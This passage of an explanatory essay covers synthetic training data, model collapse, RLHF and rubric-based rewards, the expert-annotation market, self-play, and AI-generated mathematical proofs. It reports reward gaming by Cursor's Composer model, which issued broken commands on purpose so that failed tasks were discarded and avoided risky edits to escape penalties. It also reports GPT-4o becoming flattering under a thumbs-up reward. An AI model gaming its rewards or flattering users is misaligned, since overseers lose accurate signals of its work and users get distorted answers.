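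This theorem doesn't contradict the one about accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the amount of original data and ask whether the error grows forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues let real and synthetic data grow together and ask whether the error keeps falling towards zero. A model whose error levels off above zero passes the first test but fails the second. The theorems also make different assumptions about synthetic errors. In the accumulation theorem, the errors come from random noise, which matters less as data accumulate. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data are wrong in the same direction, however much there is. Real model output probably has both kinds of error. A wrong date that one model produces once is closer to noise, but a tendency that all models share won't average out.

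Dohmatob and colleagues found support for their theory in GPT-2 models trained on machine-written children's stories. In the theory, larger models generally suffer more when synthetic data differs greatly from real data, although this can reverse once a model is very large relative to its dataset. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't generally solve the problem. More elaborate mixing can help, but only if clean data grows at least as fast as synthetic data. The web is growing only slowly, and this requirement would make developers dependent on living writers, but the theorem covers synthetic data that nobody has checked.

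### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three are based on a rise in the model's average error: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. Four are based on changes in its output: losing variety, losing or blending whole categories, losing rare cases, or containing things unlike anything in the original data. In the eighth, extra data helps less than it used to.

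Two teams can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave more weight to studies whose conditions resemble real pretraining, where datasets grow, filters improve and old data is kept. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They do expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and they think the benefit of extra data may change. Schaeffer also worked on both papers that defend accumulation, so this isn't a neutral assessment, but its distinction between average error and rare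 cases is sound.

One of their arguments is less reassuring than it looks, because rare facts start to vanish with the first copy. Using the simple model that only counts words, they calculate that today's datasets are large enough for people to train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But long before then, a chatbot could lose a dialect that few people write in and still be excellent on average.

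### What a verifier adds

Developers usually check synthetic data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates examples, a verifier uses its own imperfect estimate of the right answer to accept or reject each one, and the model retrains on those that pass. The verifier gives no other feedback.

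Suppose a model estimates the slope of a line as 3, while the verifier estimates it as 2. The model generates points scattered around its own line, and the verifier rejects those too far from the verifier's line, most of which are too high. A new fit to the remaining points gives a lower slope, say 2.7. If each round removes the same 30% of the gap, the slope then falls to 2.49, 2.34, 2.24 and 2.17, and approaches 2. If the true slope is 2.2, the model improves for about four rounds and then overshoots. It ends up 0.2 away from the truth, much closer than where it started but farther than at its best.

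Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If *θ*ₖ is the model's estimate after *k* rounds and *θ*_c is the verifier's, then

E‖*θ*ₖ − *θ*_c‖² ≤ *ρ*^(2*k*) E‖*θ*₀ − *θ*_c‖² + noise,

where *ρ* is less than 1 and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction, so it keeps whatever errors it has and picks up new ones.

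The team also tried this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images and used a second network, trained on up to 60,000 real ones, to keep the most realistic tenth of its output. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. When the second network was weaker, the generator improved less or got worse. In a third test, a small language model improved at summarising news when the team kept the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, but it too levelled off.

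The generator wasn't trained on the other 59,500 images, but it benefited from them through the second network's selections. The new information came from the verifier. In both tests the verifier depended on human-made data, but the mathematics doesn't require this. A compiler or a laboratory instrument could also serve as the verifier wherever it can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, which is the basis for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

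A verifier also has limits that don't show up in the regression example. It can select only from what the generator produces, so if a model never writes a correct proof, even a perfect proof checker will reject everything. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that an essay may have no single right answer to converge on.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

Developers now deliberately use large amounts of synthetic text. The most common method in pretraining is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a human document, for example as questions and answers, while keeping its content. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens, and several recent language models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining.

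Rephrased text works best as a supplement to ordinary web text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text, and model-generated textbook-style text did notably worse on many subjects. Models with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data than smaller ones. This suggests that the value comes more from the human document and its new format than from what the bigger model knows.

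*It's All Training* (2026), from the French AI company PleIAs and its academic partners, describes a more extreme experiment. The team started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources, about 80 million tokens in all, and generated a dataset called SYNTH with almost 80 billion, or roughly 1,000 synthetic tokens for each original one. One model wrote questions about each passage, and another used the passage to write the reasoning and the answer. Asking a single large model for varied questions had produced repetitive phrasing, so the team chose the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user and the style at random. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to sound confident even when it has no basis for an answer.

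A model with about 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, although Qwen3-0.6B was trained on at least 80 times as many tokens. The team also trained an identical model on English Wikipedia itself, repeated about 17 times, and then taught it to answer questions. This model scored at least 16 points lower than the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and at least 11 points lower on open-ended ones.

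A small model can therefore learn far more from repackaged human text than from repeated training on the original. But SYNTH doesn't show that models can do without the wider archive of human writing. Its examples of good reasoning came from a frontier model that had presumably learned from an enormous amount of it. The SYNTH model also did badly on tests of general knowledge, because the source articles covered too little. Similarly, an early version of Microsoft's Phi models learned mainly from synthetic textbooks, but later versions brought back selected web pages.

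Developers are building checks into the process of generating synthetic data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that, once a model stops improving, trains a text generator to write what the model hasn't yet learned and rewards the generator for staying faithful to the source document. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA software that checks synthetic records with automatic tests and AI judges. To produce a database query, for instance, the software creates a database layout, writes a request and a query, checks that the query is valid and then grades it. NVIDIA has used such data to develop its Nemotron models.

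Rephrasing eases the shortage of training text because developers can get more out of each document. But it adds no facts beyond those already in the document or the model that rewrites it.

### Learning from older models

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that even old, unplanned AI output is worth training on. The usual objection relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If *X* is the world, *Y* a model's training data and *Z* text that the model produces from *Y* alone, then

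*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A model's output can't contain more information about the world than its training data did, so a new model with the same data should gain nothing from it.

Gwern replies first that a new model often doesn't have the data the older model was trained on. OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3's output may preserve traces of books that later models never saw. People also give chatbots private documents, and a published answer may be the only public record of what was in them. Vu and colleagues found that when models from different developers learn from one another's published output, each can pick up things that only another developer's private data contained, although the models also become more alike.

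The old model's output may also carry people's judgements. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 drafts adds up to 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and someone who points out a mistake may add more. In both cases the useful information comes from people, and the old model only passes it on.

The third benefit is stored computation, which doesn't require people. No real model extracts everything its data imply, so a new model can learn things it would not have worked out for itself from output that took a lot of computation to produce. Gwern's example is chess. The rules determine the best move in every position, so records of games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, contain no information beyond the rules. A language model trained on those records could still learn to play good fast chess without searching through possible moves, because Stockfish had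 already done the searching.

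## How much do developers still need from living people?

A language model can learn chess from the engine Stockfish because the rules define winning. But developers have to get the standards for clear explanations and tactful refusals from people, because no rules define them. They pay people to write and grade answers, and they record what users do with the finished product.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

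The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on them. The model then writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people say which ones they prefer. Developers usually ask for comparisons rather than scores because people compare answers more consistently than they score them. Two people who would score the same answer 5 and 7 may still agree that it is better than another one.

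People can't compare every answer a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

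The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and so maximises

average reward − *β* × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that two answers are equally likely at first and one scores a point higher. With *β* = 1, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With *β* = 0.2, it becomes about 148 times as likely.

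Developers need the penalty because a reward model only estimates what people like. If the penalty is too weak, the language model learns to produce answers that score well but people would dislike, such as long and overconfident ones. Its answers also become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model gets less reliable and developers have to collect new comparisons.

The amount of human work can still be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model it announced in January 2022. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

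### Principles and rubrics

Developers have since had AI systems make many of the comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people write a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers, and the developer trains the reward model on its choices instead of people's. Anthropic's original experiment still used human comparisons to judge how helpful the answers were.

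In AI feedback, a model compares answers using a written principle, and one principle can replace thousands of human comparisons. But the model can pick the more considerate of two answers only because it learned from human writing in its training data what people tend to find considerate. AI feedback therefore mostly replaces new human judgments with what people wrote before the training data ended.

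A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular task, often with points attached. For a request to review a lease, a lawyer might write a rubric that gives three points for noticing an unlawful notice period and two for citing the right statute, and deducts five for inventing a court case. An AI judge checks each item, and the total becomes the reward. Proof checkers and software tests can provide rewards without a rubric, but they can't be used to assess the quality of legal advice.

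Rubrics save a lot of human time because developers can reuse them. Suppose a lawyer spends five hours writing a task and its rubric, and a model attempts the task 1,000 times during training. Grading every attempt by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours, 50 times as long as the lawyer spent. But a mistake in the rubric affects every grade. Yi and colleagues found that training with an imperfect verifier pulls a model towards the verifier's standard, including its errors.

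People therefore still check how well rubrics work. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Snorkel has human reviewers grade models' work using rubrics that can run to several pages. A rubric for a programming task has to cover all the security and performance requirements. When two reviewers score the same answer differently, the cause is usually an inconsistency in the rubric, and Snorkel uses such cases to improve it.

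### The market for experts

Companies that recruit people for this work have grown very quickly. One of the largest is Mercor, which started as a recruitment business and now says it has over five million experts in its network. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what the company has earned in a year. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives a more solid figure from financial documents, $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year.

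The table adds figures from SiliconANGLE (2025) and from Verdict, which relayed reporting by Reuters on Mercor's older rivals, Surge AI and Scale AI.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 2024 | over $1 billion | Verdict |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Verdict |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100 million, annualised | SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | September 2025 | over $450 million, annualised | SiliconANGLE |
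| Mercor | January–June 2026 | $614 million | The Information |
| Snorkel AI | September 2026 | $375 million, annualised | Deutscher |

Mercor's revenue figures include everything its customers pay. It pays about two thirds of that to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). The contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, therefore earned around $400 million in six months. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

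Some of this growth only replaced sales that Scale AI lost. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and OpenAI and Google reportedly began moving their work elsewhere because they didn't want a competitor to learn their research priorities. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading labs (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). The cuts could be an early sign of falling demand, but Scale would probably have cut jobs anyway after losing major customers to its rivals.

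In older labelling projects, people supplied the correct answer to each example. Now experts more often write difficult tasks without answers, along with rubrics for grading attempts. AI companies also want copies of workplace software in which agents can practise. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitations of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack. An agent could make mistakes reconciling invoices in such a copy without costing anyone money, but somebody who knows bookkeeping still has to decide what the invoices should contain and which mistakes matter.

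Snorkel's first product was meant to remove people from data labelling by automating it with statistical methods. In 2025 the company switched to selling finished datasets, which rely on tens of thousands of human experts, and that business grew more than 18-fold in nearly a year.

Some developers also use their own staff. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted elite engineers into a 6,500-person unit to label data, and that many people in the unit were furious about its work. Meta also collected data on how its employees worked, much as robotics companies record people demonstrating physical tasks. It paused the programme after employees objected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026).

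### Learning from users

Users supply far more data than paid experts do, and usually for free. In mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. Most prompts don't evaluate the model's answers, but follow-up messages often do, for example by correcting a date, complaining that the answer missed the point, or including an error message. Programmers also give feedback when they keep or delete code that a model suggests.

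The coding company Cursor uses this kind of feedback to update its Composer model while people are using it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that begins with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs its usual tests to check whether the new version has got worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is nearly always about the version in training or one very close to it.

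Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Live training made the model's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may itself have made some users less dissatisfied. Jackson and colleagues don't compare these gains with those from the same amount of training in simulated workplaces, so the result shows that live feedback is useful but not that Composer needs it.

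The developers say they wanted real users because the person giving a coding model instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer it works on, which can be copied fairly accurately. Another model can imitate the user, but it will get some things wrong, and the coding model will learn to satisfy the simulated user.

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor measured satisfaction. Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model began deliberately issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards. Training depended on some people to provide feedback and on others to notice that the feedback was rewarding the wrong behavior.

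Even honest feedback can have this effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery. Many people like praise but don't want an assistant that praises every business idea they have.

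### Is the need shrinking?

A developer's spending on expert work equals the number of tasks times the hours of human work per task times the hourly pay. Reusable rubrics and AI judges reduce the hours per task. Meanwhile, developers want models to do more kinds of work, and specialists cost more than people without expertise who judge which paragraph reads better. If hours per task fell by 90% while developers bought 15 times as many tasks at twice the hourly pay, spending would triple. Mercor's rising sales are therefore compatible with a steep fall in human work per task.

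People's feedback on a task also becomes less useful as the model improves. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of attempts that pass, so it falls from 0.25 when the model passes half the time to about 0.01 when it passes 99% of the time. Developers then need harder tasks and people who can still tell good attempts from bad ones.

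Mercor's chief executive expects this to continue for a long time. Foody (2026) writes that "as models grow more capable, the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which also announced that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion. He has an interest in saying so, but customers' behaviour offers some support. In March 2026 hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by July, according to 茄子, yet Mercor's revenue kept rising. The other big customers apparently didn't think they could easily replace Mercor or do without it.

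Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives an idea of how much work developers have yet to cover. It matched 29 public benchmarks to an official list of American occupations and found that only 208 of 923 had at least one task with five or more test questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses. Models may still do well at the jobs these benchmarks don't cover, and developers have private tests that the map leaves out.

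Models could also surpass human experts. If a model writes better contracts than any lawyer, lawyers will struggle to grade its work, and hiring more of them won't help much. Developers would have to rely on outcomes, such as whether a contract holds up in court, or on other AI systems. So the market for experts could shrink either because models no longer need their help or because experts can no longer provide it.

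Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company wants it done. Models can probably learn most of the general skill once and keep it. But a company's managers can change its policies and standards at any time, so even a very capable model has to learn them from the company.

### Preferences are facts about people

When people compare two answers, they may be checking facts or reporting their own reactions. Measuring ethanol's boiling point with a thermometer is a better way to check an answer about it than asking people which answer they prefer. But someone who prefers the gentler of two condolence letters is reporting their own reaction, which an AI system can't measure without observing people in some way.

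Models can predict many preferences from old writing, or AI feedback wouldn't work. But the predictions go out of date as tastes change. Suppose 70% of users preferred detailed answers when a model's training data ended, and two years later only 45% do. An AI judge with no newer information would keep rewarding detail. Collecting more of its judgments wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all be based on the same old data.

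It wouldn't take many people to discover the change. In a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*),

or 3 percentage points when *n* is 1,000. The size of the whole population doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 people could represent a billion users on this question almost as well as they could represent a small town. A developer might always need people for their preferences and yet need very few of them at a time.

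The poll has to reach the right people. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT weren't a random sample of its users, and experts whom Mercor recruits for their knowledge of tax law may have unusual tastes in prose. An average also hides individual differences. If 45% of users want detail, a model that gives everyone short answers will disappoint them, and the only way to find out who they are is to ask users or watch what they do.

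## Can AI systems produce new knowledge without new human data?

A program can use the rules of chess to determine who has won a game, without the human reports it would need to detect a change in users' tastes. In 2017 DeepMind relied on this to train AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. It began with random moves and played against itself. This is the simplest kind of self-play, training in which a system generates its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results.

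AlphaZero's neural network estimates how promising each legal move is and who is likely to win. Before moving, the program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ.

Here *z* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's forecast of it, *p*ₐ is the probability the network gave to move *a*, and *π*ₐ is the share of the search that went to that move. The first term makes the forecasts more accurate. The second trains the network to predict which moves a search would favour, so the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

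AlphaZero improved by learning only from its own output, while the language models in the collapse experiments got worse. The difference is that the rules of the game, rather than the network's own evaluation of its play, determined the result of each game.

### Tests and proof checkers as judges

Language models can learn in a similar way, without anyone showing them how to solve a problem, wherever a computer can check their answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries the same problem many times, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts succeed, a common method subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.43. Each success then counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts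 more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

The developer still needs problems. Someone has to supply the right answers for arithmetic problems and tests for programming problems. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a developer can give a model a statement that nobody has proved, because the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question a mathematician had in mind, so a person or another system has to do that.

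Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove the human-written problems as well. They used one language model in two roles, a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output Python produces when it runs the program. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results gives 12 for the input [1, 2, 3].

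The proposer can hide the program, its input or its output. If it hides the output, the solver has to work out what the program will return. If it hides the input, the solver can answer [1, 2, 3] or [6], because Python only checks that the result is 12. If it hides the program, it supplies several inputs and outputs with a short description, and the solver writes a program that must also work on examples it hasn't seen. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice.

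The solver earns a point for a correct answer. If *s* is the fraction of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and nothing if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver always or never gets right therefore earns the proposer no reward. The reward is highest for tasks that are barely solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while a task solved in four of eight earns 0.5.

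The process started from a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives. The table compares the resulting model with earlier models of the same size (about seven billion parameters), whose developers trained them on collections of existing problems. The models are built on different versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Model | Curated problems used | Average on coding tests | Average on maths tests |
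|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before this training | none | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 |

The gain in maths is more surprising, since the model had practised only on programs. But two models trained on existing maths problems still did better in that subject. The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people had invented Python and chosen the three kinds of task.

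How much a model gains from self-play seems to depend on what it already knows. In the same experiment, versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps while the two larger ones were still improving. Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model, gained 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from training on existing maths problems.

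Self-play is less reliable without an outside judge. R-Zero, a system from August 2025, had one copy of a model write maths questions and another answer each one several times, and it treated the most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Checking answers by running Python code avoids this problem, because Python runs hard programs as accurately as easy ones.

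### Mathematicians in a locked building

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people can produce new knowledge without new outside data, and that this is more impressive than what AlphaZero did. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new information. Humanity has done the same on a larger scale, developing mathematics, science and industry from scratch, with no outside teacher supplying training data. If people could do this, a machine should in principle be able to as well.

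Byrnes thinks this kind of progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without any fixed limit. A system that did all three could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know. These steps are close to the cycle that Mesoudi and Thornton use to define cumulative culture.

Selection can rely on new evidence from outside or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Mathematicians worked for thousands of years without proof assistants, so they must have relied on discernment, and their discernment improved with practice. He thinks AI systems will need it too, because no program can reliably judge a legal argument, a military strategy or a theory in macroeconomics. He sees some truth in the objection that these are exactly the fields in which people make little progress, but thinks it is far too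 strong.

The comparison with humanity is weaker for industry than for mathematics. Nobody taught our ancestors to smelt iron, but they had ore, fire and many failed attempts to learn from. Byrnes allows for this, since he counts experiments as one way to select ideas. His argument shows that a closed group can learn without outside teachers, but the group may still need access to the physical world.

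Byrnes doubts that current language models have the full set of ingredients, partly because their weights stay the same when they work out something new within their context window, the limited amount of text they can consider at once. When a scientific community finds a mistake, the next textbook leaves it out and students learn from the better version. Byrnes saw nothing comparable in the models available when he wrote, and early in 2026 he still expected that language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years would not build up knowledge as people have.

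Developers could train each model on the finished work of the one before. Byrnes thinks this might help a little, but he expects the model to absorb its own errors along with its insights, become more confident in them and eventually get worse. The study by Song and colleagues offers some support for this prediction, since models that chose which of their own programs to train on judged their code more leniently as it got worse.

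Byrnes was partly answering the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who had argued in 2023 that AI training already includes culture. Pope wrote that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and that human abilities grew rapidly once people could pass on what they had learned. In his view, AI systems have already taken this step, because every new model begins by learning from the human record. He therefore sees no reason to expect AI to repeat the sudden jump in ability that culture gave our ancestors. Byrnes replies that Pope explains how ideas spread but says too little about how people pick the good ones and build on them.

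Pope addresses selection by arguing that a system can teach itself in any field where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can write many answers, score them and train on the best. Both sides agree that judgement is necessary, and they disagree mostly about whether a model's judgement can keep improving when nothing outside the model corrects it.

As far as Byrnes knew when he wrote his essay, no AI system had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, though he recognized that this could quickly become outdated.

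### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1. Larger numbers can give more neighbours, but they also require larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum number of pairs is *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

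The AI proof replaces the grid's whole numbers with number fields, which are larger number systems made by adding quantities such as √5 to the fractions. A suitable number field can be drawn as a regular lattice of points with *f* coordinates, where each coordinate is a position on a plane. The proof shows that the field contains many numbers of size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these numbers to a lattice point gives another point one unit away in every coordinate, so keeping only one coordinate leaves a set of points in the plane with many pairs exactly one unit apart.

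The gain comes from making *f* larger and larger. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, show that the set has at most *A*^*f* points and, apart from a factor of two, at least *B*^*f* unit distances, where *A* and *B* don't depend on *f*. The number of distances is then at least about

*n*^(log *B* / log *A*).

If *B* is larger than *A*, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount however many points there are, which contradicts Erdős's conjecture. In the explicit example the excess is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess is enough.

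Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof, also traced where its parts came from.

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The question and the grid construction | Erdős |
| Ever larger number fields that keep *A* and *B* fixed | Golod and Shafarevich, whose work others had already used for codes and sphere packings |
| A counting argument for finding numbers of size 1 | similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh |
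| Letting the number field grow without limit in this problem | the OpenAI model |
| A simpler version that needs only one prime number | Will Sawin, after reading the AI proof |

The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing. Even a shortened version of its reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*. Its reasoning included the line "Number fields deserve a closer look". Others had thought of using number fields to find counterexamples, but most experts believed the conjecture was true. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks the model succeeded partly because it kept pursuing approaches that people would have considered a waste of time. He also stresses that people took part in the process.

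The model relied heavily on the archive but didn't need new mathematics from people. Much of the human work after the proof was to help other people confirm that it was correct and understand it. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reports that the result is correct but strains the field's customs for checking proofs and crediting ideas. Credit is hard to assign because the proof uses so many older ideas without copying any of them.

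### What the proofs say about Byrnes and Pope

The disproof fits Pope's view well. The model could apply number theory to a geometry problem because it had already learned both in pretraining, whereas most mathematicians specialise in one. The disproof also suggests that language models are better at telling promising ideas from hopeless ones than a sceptic would expect. A model that couldn't do this would probably have got lost in 75,000 words of reasoning, and it apparently had no proof checker to correct it along the way. However, we can't tell from a published success how many other problems the model failed to solve.

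Another experiment bears on accumulation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a problem over several rounds. After OpenAI's announcement, the system's developers gave it the unit distance problem with internet access switched off. Over 15 rounds, the system recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. It ended with a 22-page draft built on the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The developers chose the problem knowing it was solvable, an advantage OpenAI didn't have. But the system did build on its own earlier work for 15 rounds without any change to its weights, which is more than Byrnes saw in the models of early 2025. That is still far from building a new field of mathematics and then another on top of it.

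On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show that calculating the permanent, a quantity obtained by adding and multiplying entries in a square table of numbers, takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. They surpass the answers to Paul Erdős's questions that Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described in August as AI's greatest mathematical successes.

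An internal OpenAI model's work on exotic spheres followed on 4 December. These are four-dimensional spaces that can be stretched continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary sphere. GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that their existence disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

Lean has checked the main result on exotic spheres, and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have Lean versions. For these results, a program can do the checking that the nine mathematicians did for the unit distance proof. People contributed the questions, the definitions and much of Lean's library of earlier mathematics, but all of that is now part of the archive, which an AI system could go on using even if every mathematician retired.

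These successes don't settle the harder part of the argument, because Lean provides the kind of outside check that Byrnes says most fields lack. Lean also checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem matters. It would accept a proof that a particular 500-digit number is prime as readily as a proof about exotic spheres, and Absolute Zero's proposer would earn its reward for either if the difficulty was right. In all three of the 2026 cases, people had decided decades earlier that the question was worth asking. A system could produce true theorems without such decisions, but it might still need them to produce theorems that mathematicians would care about, at least until it had learned to predict their interests.

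### AI systems that do AI research

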